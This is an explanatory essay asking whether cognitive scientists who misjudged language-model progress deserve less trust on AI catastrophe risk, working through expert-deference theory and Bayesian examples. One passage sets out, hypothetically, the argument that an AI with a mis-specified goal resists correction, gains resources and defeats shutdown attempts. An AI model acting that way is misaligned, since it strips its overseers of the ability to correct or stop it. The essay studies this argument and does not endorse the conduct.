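# Should cognitive scientists who misjudged language models be trusted less on AI risk?

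## What is the question, and whose opinions are at issue?

In the autumn of 2026 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander traded open letters about whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stood by his claim that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied partly by pointing out that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker had doubted that OpenAI's text-producing GPT models would get much better, and that they then did.

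Like Pinker, several well-known cognitive scientists and linguists doubted that language models could do things the models later did, and some of them also dismiss the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. The question is whether their mistake about language models is a reason to give less weight to their opinion about catastrophe. The answer depends partly on AI, but much of it depends on the more general problem of how people who cannot settle a question for themselves should treat an expert who got a related question wrong.

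### Language models and scaling

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Engineers make one by running huge amounts of text through a neural network, a web of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. When the network gives the actual next word too low a probability, a training procedure changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. To write, the trained program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or to solve problems whose answers they can check.

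In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) similarly writes that a language model models the distribution of word forms in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words. Few people would dispute that account of the basic operation, but people disagree about what it rules out. Predicting the next line of a proof might require something that works like reasoning, or regularities in wording might be enough. Bender objects that people who credit the models with reasoning are extrapolating from finite sets of test questions, without a theory of how the system gets the answers.

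Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters, without changing its basic design. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters; GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and much the same architecture. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether, as n grows, some GPT-n will do all the intellectual work that humans do. He had been arguing about this by email with Alexander, Pinker, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. By his account, he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while the other four were on the whole more impressed by its blunders.

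Everyone in that exchange could see the same outputs. GPT-3 might fail to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. That failure could mean that the design lacks something that making the model larger won't supply, or just that the model is still too small. Building GPT-4 would have shown which explanation was right, at least for that task, in a way that studying GPT-3 more closely would not.

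Capability skepticism is doubt that language models, or larger versions of them, can perform some task or reach some level of ability. Such doubts vary in strength. "This model can't do sums" is a report that may be accurate. "No larger model of this kind will do sums" is a forecast that tests of later models can refute. "No machine will ever understand a sum" may be untestable, depending on what the speaker means by understanding. Skeptics shift between these three kinds of claim, and so do critics looking for their errors.

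### Why anyone asked cognitive scientists

Cognitive science studies how minds perceive, learn, remember, reason and use language. It draws on psychology, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and its ties to AI go back to the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name. As Bender recounts, the project's proposal rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Some researchers have since built programs to study minds, because they think we understand what we can build. (Bender sides with critics who think that trying to engineer a replica of human thought has held cognitive science back.) So when programs began to write fluent prose, it was natural to ask the people who had spent their careers studying how humans do it.

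They also had methods to offer. Babies and animals cannot explain how they solved a problem, so psychologists invented experiments to distinguish real competence from a lucky shortcut. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest on Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), proposes adapting those experiments to AI. Her cautionary examples include a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik directly compares AI with children in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

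None of this yet makes a cognitive scientist an authority on catastrophe, though Pinker has argued that cognitive science is relevant there too. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces a passage in which he complained that talk of an existential threat from AI had become disconnected from cognitive psychology, evolutionary biology, sociology, the history of technology and other sources of knowledge. If he is right, people with that knowledge should be better placed than most to judge the danger.

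Even for judgments about ability, though, relying on the field is problematic. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada points out in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* (2026) that cognitive science has strong theories of some limited aspects of thought, but until recently had remarkably little to offer on the mechanisms of open-ended language use, flexible reasoning or creativity. Those are the abilities in dispute. Someone could know a great deal about how children learn grammar and still have had no good basis for predicting what a network trained on a large part of the internet would do. That seems only to limit the field's authority, since nobody else had such a theory either.

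### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about the skeptics tend to mix up what models can do, whether capable AI would be dangerous, and whose opinion an outsider should rely on.

Disputes about what language models can do usually get settled over time, because when someone says that a model will fail at a task, anyone can check how later models perform on it. The skeptics therefore have a track record on ability, which includes claims that proved right as well as claims that proved wrong.

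Danger is harder to define, partly because people use the terms for it loosely. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both people worried about AI risk and their critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They reserve "existential" for extinction and describe two routes to it that require very different things of the technology.

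One route runs through accidents and misuse, for example when AI helps a small group make a biological or chemical weapon. This doesn't take a machine with human-like intelligence. Swoboda and colleagues cite a system for designing medicines that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The other route is an AI that pursues goals of its own against human interests, and the argument for it has several steps:

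- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so the system ends up with a goal that differs from the one they intended.
- Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains resources, so the system has reason to resist correction.
- A system that can improve itself may come to outstrip human abilities quickly.
- By the time people try to shut it down, it can anticipate and defeat the attempt.

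This second argument usually assumes that AI will reach or exceed human-level general intelligence. Someone who thinks AI will never reach that level therefore has a reason to reject the argument, but has much less reason to relax about weapons.

People can also accept that AI is capable without fearing it. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson writes that events have already proved many AI naysayers wrong, and he declines to side with them, but he is still not terrified. Marcus writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the human level, does not exist yet but presumably will. He then says he has never seen a careful account of how a superintelligent machine would get from having a motive to killing every last person. Someone could think Marcus is wrong about this without finding any mistake in his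 view of what the machines can do.

An outsider can turn to several groups for an opinion on AI risk. One is AI researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 of them, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group is people inside the AI companies. Marcus quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus objects that such people know the technology but have no special knowledge of how the rest of the world works, including war. Pinker makes a similar complaint about missing psychology and history. People worried about AI risk can reply that their critics misjudged the technology.

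Both complaints may be fair. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on machine learning, but also on weapons, institutions and human behaviour, and no profession covers all of these. No one has a track record on AI catastrophes because none has happened, so any record a reader uses has to come from other kinds of questions.

### Less weight is different from rejection

The weight of an expert's opinion is how far a reader who cannot settle the question alone moves toward that opinion because the expert holds it. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%, and an expert says 1%. If the reader averages the two with equal weight, the result is 5.5%. If the reader then learns something that cuts the expert's share to a fifth, the result is 8.2%, and with no weight at all it is 10%. Real updating is more complicated than averaging, but the direction is the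 same. Discounting an expert can at most return the reader to the starting point, so a skeptic's errors could never by themselves show that catastrophe is likely. To get above 10%, the reader would need other evidence, or a reason to think that this expert's opinions tend to be the reverse of the truth, which is a much stronger charge than unreliability.

A reader who can assess an argument should do so, and will then have less need to know who made it. For example, Pinker argues, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. His forecasts about GPT-4 don't affect whether this is a good reason to doubt that an AI could be all-powerful.

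A past error can still affect how we assess an argument if the mistaken claim was one of its premises. Suppose someone dismisses catastrophe because language models will never manage multi-step plans, and the models then manage them. That is a failed premise, and it weakens the argument no matter who makes it. An error can also be evidence about reliability, meaning how well the person judges such questions in general, even if the argument never relied on the mistaken claim. Such evidence affects only how much weight the person's opinion deserves.

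### Who thinks what

The table lists seven prominent people with their views on language models' abilities and on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and gives the year of the statement each entry is based on. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is included because he trained in experimental psychology.

| Person | On what AI can do | On catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | Any intelligence is good at some problems and not others (2026) | Most doom scenarios are "preposterous" (2026) |
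| Gary Marcus, psychologist | Not superintelligent yet, presumably will be (2026) | Many real risks; rejects extinction by 2030 (2026) |
| Melanie Mitchell, computer scientist | An "alien intelligence" that researchers lack adequate ways to measure (2026) | AI destroying humanity is "very unlikely and speculative" (2024) |
| Emily Bender, linguist | "AI" names no coherent technology; claims of reasoning are unsupported (2026) | Talk of doom is a form of hype (2025) |
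| Alison Gopnik, psychologist | Children can do things that AI still can't (2026) | No entry |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Struck by GPT-3's blunders (2022), then shaken by its successors (2023) | Fears that AI will soon eclipse humans (2023) |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | May become much smarter than humans (2023) | A serious threat to humanity (2023) |

Pinker's doubts about AI doom predate ChatGPT. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) dates them to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and contrasts them with Alexander's estimates of the odds of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. He had not softened his view by the end of November, when he appeared with Michael Shermer on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). Neither he nor Marcus thinks AI is harmless. In Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus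 warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026), Marcus predicts that it will cause deaths.

Bender's views are hard to fit into the columns because she rejects the terms of the question. If "AI" covers protein-folding programs, chess engines and chatbots that have little in common, then asking how capable it is makes little sense. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to credit actions to the people who use a system and never to the system. A sentence in which an AI seizes power breaks that rule whether or not it is true. Bender's entry on catastrophe comes from *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

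Gopnik's view of catastrophe is left blank because her comparison of AI with children is a claim about ability, and inferring a view of catastrophe from it would assume the connection in dispute. Hofstadter's case best shows that someone can misjudge language models without being relaxed about the danger. He was on the skeptical side of the 2022 emails, and within about a year he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. The entries for Hofstadter and Hinton, and Mitchell's on catastrophe, are the oldest in the table, and any of the three may have changed their mind since.

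Seven famous people are not a representative sample of cognitive scientists, especially since journalists seek out those with strong opinions. But their views differ enough to show that the field has no single position that a reader could discount. The argument began with the charge that cognitive scientists misjudged the models and also dismissed the risk of catastrophe. That charge fits Pinker best, fits Marcus only in part, and doesn't fit Hinton.

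## How does a record of errors bear on an expert's other opinions?

Someone who can't judge whether Pinker or Alexander is right about catastrophe still has to decide how to respond to their disagreement. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined what evidence a novice in that position can use. His novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to set them against a specialist's. Such a novice can't check an expert's claims against their own, as scientists often do with colleagues. A novice who trusted Pinker less because AI doom seems likely would be relying on an opinion of the kind that novices aren't entitled to use.

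In Goldman's strong sense, an expert has more true beliefs about a subject than most people, a substantial number of them, and the skill to find true answers to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it, even if their own answers are mostly wrong. A cognitive scientist who misjudged language models might lose some claim to expertise in the strong sense and still be a good guide to the arguments.

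### What a novice can go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might favour one expert over another:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other side
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interests or biases
- the experts' track records

A novice often can't judge the arguments, because only another expert can check many of the premises. But a novice can sometimes see that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some sign of superior knowledge. He warns that practised debaters can give a similar impression just by being quick and smooth.

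Counting how many experts agree can mislead. Suppose that one expert, Y, tends to adopt whatever another expert, X, believes. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to show that Y's agreement adds support for X's view only if Y is more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, a novice who has already heard X learns nothing more from Y. The survey of 1,580 AI researchers that Alexander cites is a count of this kind, and how much it adds depends on how many of the researchers worked the question out for themselves. Credentials have a similar weakness, because the people who award them look for agreement with what they regard as the basic facts of the field.

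Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some commentators similarly accuse AI companies of talking up the danger to raise their share prices or to get rules that shut out competitors. Alexander replies that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole discipline, partly because outsiders have trouble noticing it.

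Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. He argues that people who don't know a subject can sometimes check an expert's past claims about it, because a claim they couldn't judge when it was made may become easy to judge later. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone standing in the street there will know. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, onlookers can infer that the person has some special knowledge or method, without understanding what it is.

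Claims about what language models will be able to do fit this pattern unusually well, because once GPT-4 came out, anyone with access could ask it to add one trophy to two. Claims about catastrophe fit it badly. People could easily confirm in 2030 that Marcus was right to reject extinction by that year, but nobody would be alive to find that he was wrong. An estimate that the chance of catastrophe this century is 1%, or 20%, will be hard to score even in 2100, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was a good one.

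Goldman doesn't think track records solve the novice's problem in general. A juror, for instance, can't look up how often two rival witnesses have been right. Goldman also gives more weight to successes on questions with countless possible answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the moon, than to successes on yes-or-no questions, which a guesser could get right. "Will the next model be able to do this?" is a yes-or-no question, so one right or wrong answer is weak evidence, and a long run of such answers is much stronger. The track record he has in mind consists of earlier answers in the same field. Whether a mistake about language models counts against someone's judgment of catastrophic risk therefore depends on whether the two subjects belong to one field.

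### Is AI risk anyone's home field?

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) writes about people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they aren't. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. For Ballantyne, experts need enough of their field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, but they can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, though many of his views were mistaken. Similarly, a psychologist could have read the evidence of 2020 competently and been wrong about the models of 2023.

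Pauling was trespassing on medicine, which had its own experts, but many questions don't belong to a single field. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it well takes evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, a question that geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also a hybridized question, because the answer depends on weapons, institutions and human behaviour as well as machine learning.

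Even people who build AI often don't know the arguments about its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, about two thirds of them academics. Among them, 63% knew no more than the name of instrumental convergence, the idea, used in the argument about uncontrolled AI, that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and gain resources. The AI safety researchers in the sample knew such ideas better but were slightly less familiar with machine learning. They also agreed less that people overstate the catastrophic risks, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

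The least worried respondents were the least familiar with the safety concepts, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity lowers concern. But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so their concern could explain their familiarity. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

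AI safety researchers probably have the best claim to the subject, but people mostly go into AI safety because they think the danger is serious, so choosing to defer to them would largely decide the answer. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne on the blog *Noahpinion*, raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Critics draw those boundaries where it suits them. After Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humans might not be here in five years, Marcus objected that some of what Coxon says is outside his expertise. Plenty of people would say the same about a psychologist like Marcus who discusses neural networks.

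Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that evidence from the trespasser's own field already settles the question, or that the trespasser's skills carry over. He thinks people can seldom justify any of them. His doubts about skills come partly from experiments on learning. Boys who had learned how water bends light adapted faster than other boys when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed at a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure. When historians and high-school students interpreted documents from the Battle of Lexington, specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students.

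These tests measure puzzle-solving and interpretation, which are quite different from forecasting, but they suggest that skill declines as the new task becomes less like the old one. That should worry a cognitive scientist who assumes that a career spent studying minds is good preparation for judging the risk of AI catastrophe. Ballantyne compares such a person to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without having studied it, and whom we should want to hear play before we believe the claim.

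The same finding weakens the complaint about the skeptics' record, though, because if skill on one kind of question doesn't carry over to another, lack of skill may not either. A critic may say that Pinker shouldn't judge AI risk because it isn't his field, and also that his mistakes about language models show that he judges AI risk badly. These complaints are in tension, because the further apart two subjects are, the less a mistake about one reveals about someone's judgment of the other.

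Ballantyne thinks that trespassers, instead of keeping quiet, can learn the other field, work with people from it, or make narrower claims. They can also make a claim conditional on what another field finds. A psychologist might say that if engineers manage to build a system that plans for months at a time, nothing psychologists know about intelligence implies that it will want power. Engineers have no special authority over that claim, and a failed forecast about GPT-4 doesn't undermine it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a justified trespasser must know whom to defer to, and how.

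### An error as evidence about reliability

Evidence about reliability and a failed premise call for different arithmetic. All the numbers used to work through them here are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.6 chance that an expert is a good judge of AI capability and a 0.4 chance that the expert is a poor one. A good judge misses a forecast 20% of the time. A poor judge misses 50% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. The expert makes a forecast and misses:

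- The chance of a good judge who misses is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.
- The chance of a poor judge who misses is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
- The chance that this expert is a good judge is now 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.20) = 0.375.

If the expert misses three independent forecasts, the two products become 0.6 × 0.2³ = 0.0048 and 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.05, and the chance that the expert is a good judge falls to about 0.09. Forecasts are independent here if, for a judge of given quality, missing one doesn't make missing another more likely. Doubts about GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 may not be independent. Someone who believes that a network trained on text can never learn arithmetic will be wrong about all three for the same reason. Those three misses should count as one, which leaves the chance at 0.375. If the misses only partly share a cause, the chance is between 0.09 and 0.375.

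The same caution applies when several people are wrong together. In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) told 100 participants that an economist was certain the stock market would crash within six months. Because a crash seemed unlikely, participants trusted the economist less. Trust rose when other economists made the same forecast, then fell when participants learned that the economists all came from one school of thought. Shared training weakens agreement as evidence that people are right, and it should also weaken a shared error as evidence that each of them is unreliable. If four linguists doubted GPT-3 because they had all learned the same theory of language, their error is good evidence against the theory but much weaker evidence about the linguists themselves.

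An expert's correct forecasts also count as evidence. With these numbers, a good judge is right 80% of the time and a poor one 50%, so each correct forecast multiplies the odds that the expert is a good judge by 1.6, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.4. Two correct forecasts therefore almost exactly cancel one wrong one. A critic who collects only someone's worst predictions leaves out the correct ones, and can make nearly anyone look like a poor judge.

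The effect of a miss also depends heavily on the assumption that good judges seldom miss. If a question is so hard that good judges would get it wrong 45% of the time, one miss lowers the probability that an expert is a good judge only from 0.6 to 0.57. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls that even most computer scientists didn't anticipate the rapid success of deep learning, the technique behind language models. If he is right, a cognitive scientist who also failed to anticipate it made the same mistake as many good judges.

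The calculation assumes that the reader can identify a miss by looking at what happened, but people often go by whether they agree with the claim. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of Anna, who sees an acquaintance claim that vaccines cause autism. Since she doubts the claim, it seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance somewhat less, and perhaps also to doubt the claim somewhat less. But in the simulations in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), agents who revised their trust this way did about as well as agents who never changed it, and somewhat worse when the source was very reliable.

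One problem is that a belief can lower people's trust in anyone who contradicts it, and the lower trust then leads them to dismiss objections to the belief. A reader who trusts Pinker less because he dismisses catastrophe, and then ignores his view of catastrophe because of that lower trust, is reasoning in a circle. Trusting him less because of a forecast about GPT-4 avoids this circularity.

### From capability to risk

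The miss lowers the probability that the expert is a good judge of capability from 0.6 to 0.375. How much it should lower trust in the expert on catastrophic risk depends on transfer, which is how far accuracy on one kind of question predicts accuracy on another. Suppose good judges of capability have a 0.5 chance of being sound on risk, and poor judges have a 0.4 chance. Trust in the expert on risk then falls from 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46 to 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.4, or about 0.44. If the chances are instead 0.7 and 0.2, the same miss lowers trust on risk from 0.50 to 0.39.

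| What the reader has seen | Chance of being a good judge of capability | Trust on risk, weak transfer (0.5 and 0.4) | Trust on risk, strong transfer (0.7 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts yet | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| One miss, or one mistake repeated | 0.375 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Three independent misses | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

If transfer is weak, trust in the expert on risk can't fall below 0.40, however many forecasts about language models the expert gets wrong. So the strength of transfer matters at least as much as the number of errors. Researchers have used forecasting tournaments to try to measure that strength for groups of people.

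When judging a particular person, it helps to look at where their mistake came from. *Evaluating expertise*, an online essay, contrasts a "black box" approach, which looks only at how accurate someone has been, with a "clear box" approach, which looks at how they reach conclusions. The clear-box approach gives a better idea of how far someone's expertise generalises, and it should also give a better idea of how far their mistakes do.

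In 2015 Matthews wrote an article for Vox that treated worry about AI as a distraction from helping the poor, and he now says he was obviously wrong. He blames two habits. He assumed that mainstream institutions would already be reacting if the issue were serious, and he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. Both habits would distort a judgment about the danger of AI as easily as one about its progress, so an error about one probably bears strongly on his opinion of the other. The connection would be weaker for someone whose only mistake was a technical one about what neural networks can learn.

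Matthews also now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI and its dangers "much, much more", although he calls this a blunt heuristic. He credits them mostly with correct forecasts about AI progress and investment. Those forecasts justify more trust in their fears only to the extent that accuracy about progress carries over to accuracy about danger. A critic of the skeptics needs the same assumption.

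### An error as a failed premise

Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that AI becomes highly capable and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, for an overall chance of 1%. AI then improves so much that a 90% chance of high capability becomes sensible. If nothing else changes, the estimate of catastrophe should now be 9%. The reader can make this correction without thinking less of the expert's judgment.

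Another expert also says 1%, but was always certain that AI would become highly capable and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% if it does. This expert's overall estimate, 100% × 1%, already assumes that AI will progress, so seeing that progress happen doesn't change it. Changing it would require an argument about how dangerous highly capable AI is.

The multiplication is a simplification because it leaves out catastrophes that don't need a highly capable AI, such as chemical attacks. The other factor may also change, since watching capable systems arrive could make a careful person more or less worried about controlling them.

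To apply the correction, the reader has to know what the expert assumed, and this is often unclear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates of p(doom), slang for the probability someone gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The estimates range from 0% to almost 100%. The paper then gives scenarios, each with four component probabilities, that are consistent with such totals. It presents the components as rough guesses, only loosely based on the experts' own accounts, and different components could produce the same totals. An estimate of 1% doesn't show whether the person doubts the technology or the danger, so the reader has to check the person's stated reasons.

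Critics sometimes use the same error both to question an expert's judgment and to rebut the expert's argument. Alexander, for example, cites Pinker's failed forecasts to suggest that Pinker is stubborn and to rebut his claim that intelligence isn't a quantity anyone can extrapolate.

### What happens to the reader's own estimate

Suppose the reader has no independent view and averages the estimates of two experts, a skeptic who says 1% and a worried expert who says 20%. With equal weights, the result is 10.5%. With one third of the weight on the skeptic, it is 13.7%. Ignoring the skeptic gives 20%.

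One third is a heavy discount. A reader who starts by trusting both experts equally, and weights them in proportion to trust on risk, would need about three independent misses and strong transfer to reach it. A single miss raises the reader's estimate from 10.5% to 11.7% if transfer is strong, and to 10.7% if it is weak.

Correcting a failed premise can change the average more than giving the skeptic's estimate less weight. If the skeptic's 1% should really be 9%, the average is 14.5% even with equal weights. This is a reason to look for failed premises before arguing about whether someone is trustworthy.

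The method of averaging also matters. When one estimate is many times the other, the larger one dominates a plain average. A geometric average of the odds gives about 5% with equal weights and about 8% with one third of the weight on the skeptic. Discounting the skeptic raises the estimate under both methods, but the choice of method makes a bigger difference than the discount does.

### Errors that all lean one way

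So far, a poor judge has meant someone who answers at random. Merdes and colleagues compare two mathematical models of trust that differ on this point. In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source gives answers that are unrelated to the truth. In one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, reliability ranges from always right, through random, to always wrong. A source that is always wrong can be very useful to a listener who knows this, because, unlike a random source, it still has "a lawful relationship with the truth", as Merdes and colleagues put it.

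Hardly any expert is always wrong, and a listener who looks for such people may mistake honest ones for liars. But errors that all lean one way are fairly common, and a listener can correct for them. If a kitchen scale always reads 50 grams light, the cook can add 50 grams and keep using it.

Suppose a skeptic gave each of ten AI abilities a 10% chance of appearing by some date, and six of them appeared. The next time the skeptic gives an AI ability 10%, a reader would do better to treat it as about 60%. Suppose the skeptic also estimates a 1% risk of catastrophe by multiplying a 10% chance that AI becomes highly capable by a 10% chance that capable AI would cause a catastrophe. Correcting the first number to 60% raises the estimate to 6%. The record gives no reason to change the second number. Raising it too would take some evidence that the skeptic underestimates bad outcomes in general,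 not just what AI can do.

Ignoring the skeptic would discard that other judgment, which may draw on real knowledge of how people and institutions behave. It would also count the errors too heavily against the skeptic, because errors in the same direction probably share a cause, so the six surprises are closer to one mistake than to six.

### What makes an error count for more

No formula turns a list of failed forecasts into a weight, but some features of an error should make a reader take it more seriously:

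- The error concerned the same subject as the present opinion. Underestimating how fast AI would improve is a bad sign for someone's next forecast of AI progress. It is a much weaker sign for a forecast of how governments would respond to a dangerous system.
- The expert used the same method both times. If someone once argued from a definition of intelligence that machines would never write a good essay, and now argues from the same definition that they could never outwit us, the failure of the earlier argument is a reason to distrust the later one.
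- The expert was very confident. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, squares the gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. A forecaster who gave 40% to something that then happened scores 0.36, and one who gave it 1% scores 0.98. People who only said "I doubt it" should get some credit for the doubt.
- There were many errors with separate causes, and not one mistake made many times.
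- The expert hasn't acknowledged the error. Someone who admits a mistake and can say what caused it, as Matthews does, may have stopped making it, whereas someone who denies it probably still reasons in the same way. Admitting a mistake is easy, though, and better forecasts afterwards are stronger evidence that the person has learned from it.

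## How wrong were these skeptics about language models?

Better models can refute some of the skeptics' claims but not others. In 2022 Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, and anyone can check those forecasts then. Also in 2022, Pinker doubted that bigger GPT models would avoid the blunders of smaller ones. He gave no date, so later models could refute his doubt but never fully confirm it. The linguist Noam Chomsky, best known for arguing that people are born with a capacity for grammar, said that language models tell us nothing about human language. That is a claim about scientific explanation, so a model could write flawless English without refuting it.

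### The 2022 exchange

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay Pinker wrote during an email argument over GPT-3, Aaronson's response, and Pinker's reply. In Pinker's view, people don't think and speak the way GPT-3 does, partly because GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years.

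The other question was whether making such models larger was the way to build better AI. Alexander expected each larger GPT to avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found in the one before. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it." Like Marcus and Davis, he argued that the models lacked a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, and that huge training sets could at best compensate for this.

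Alexander was right and Pinker was wrong about the blunders they were arguing about. GPT-4 could add one trophy to two, and GPT-5 could do harder problems. But Pinker deserves some credit for saying "perhaps". If it meant a 30% chance, his penalty under the Brier score is 0.49, compared with 0.90 for someone who had said 5% and 0.01 for someone who had said 90%.

Marcus's position was harder to test. In a passage quoted in Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. On that view, a model can pass every test its predecessor failed and still have the same defect. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 228*, Marcus also objected that Alexander had made him sound too certain by using the word "proves" to describe his view.

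The other side hedged too. Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, an index to Alexander's blog, quotes a line saying that Marcus is "possibly" right that humans have a kind of intelligence that GPTs lack. Aaronson said that nobody knew whether scaling would lead to superintelligence, but predicted that people would know vastly more by the end of the decade, including whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. Language models could do so by 2026. He also noticed that Marcus and Alexander, who had both offered bets about 2030, differed far less in their probabilities than in their rhetoric.

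Aaronson acknowledged an earlier mistake of his own in a comment reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), saying he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought it very stupid to expect human-level AI as soon as computers were fast enough, because people might need centuries of research to learn how to use that speed. Pinker also admitted in his essay that the new models had refuted his intuitions. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and AI experts also underestimated the previous 18 months of progress.

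Aaronson and Pinker mainly disagreed about whether "general intelligence" means anything, which GPT-4's arithmetic doesn't settle. Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define it, but offered the example of a simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster than the original. Pinker replied that a thousandfold speed-up would barely help in searching the vast space of possible scientific theories, and that experiments would take just as long as before. Aaronson answered that a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space, and the extra speed would add to it.

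### What Pinker said in 2019 and 2023

Alexander accuses Pinker of having thought, at each new GPT, that AI was unlikely to get any more intelligent. His earliest evidence is a remark from 2019, around the time of GPT-2. His latest is a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, from which he quotes "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker's sentence continues, "but it will improve." The interviewer had asked what would happen if these systems became "potentially exponentially better". Pinker accepted that they would improve and doubted only the speed, which contradicts the accusation. Since Alexander's summary is harsher than this remark, his reading of the 2019 one also deserves some caution.

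Pinker may still have been wrong about the speed. The length of the programming tasks that models can finish has grown roughly exponentially since 2023. But "exponentially" makes less sense for intelligence as a whole, which Pinker doesn't regard as a single quantity.

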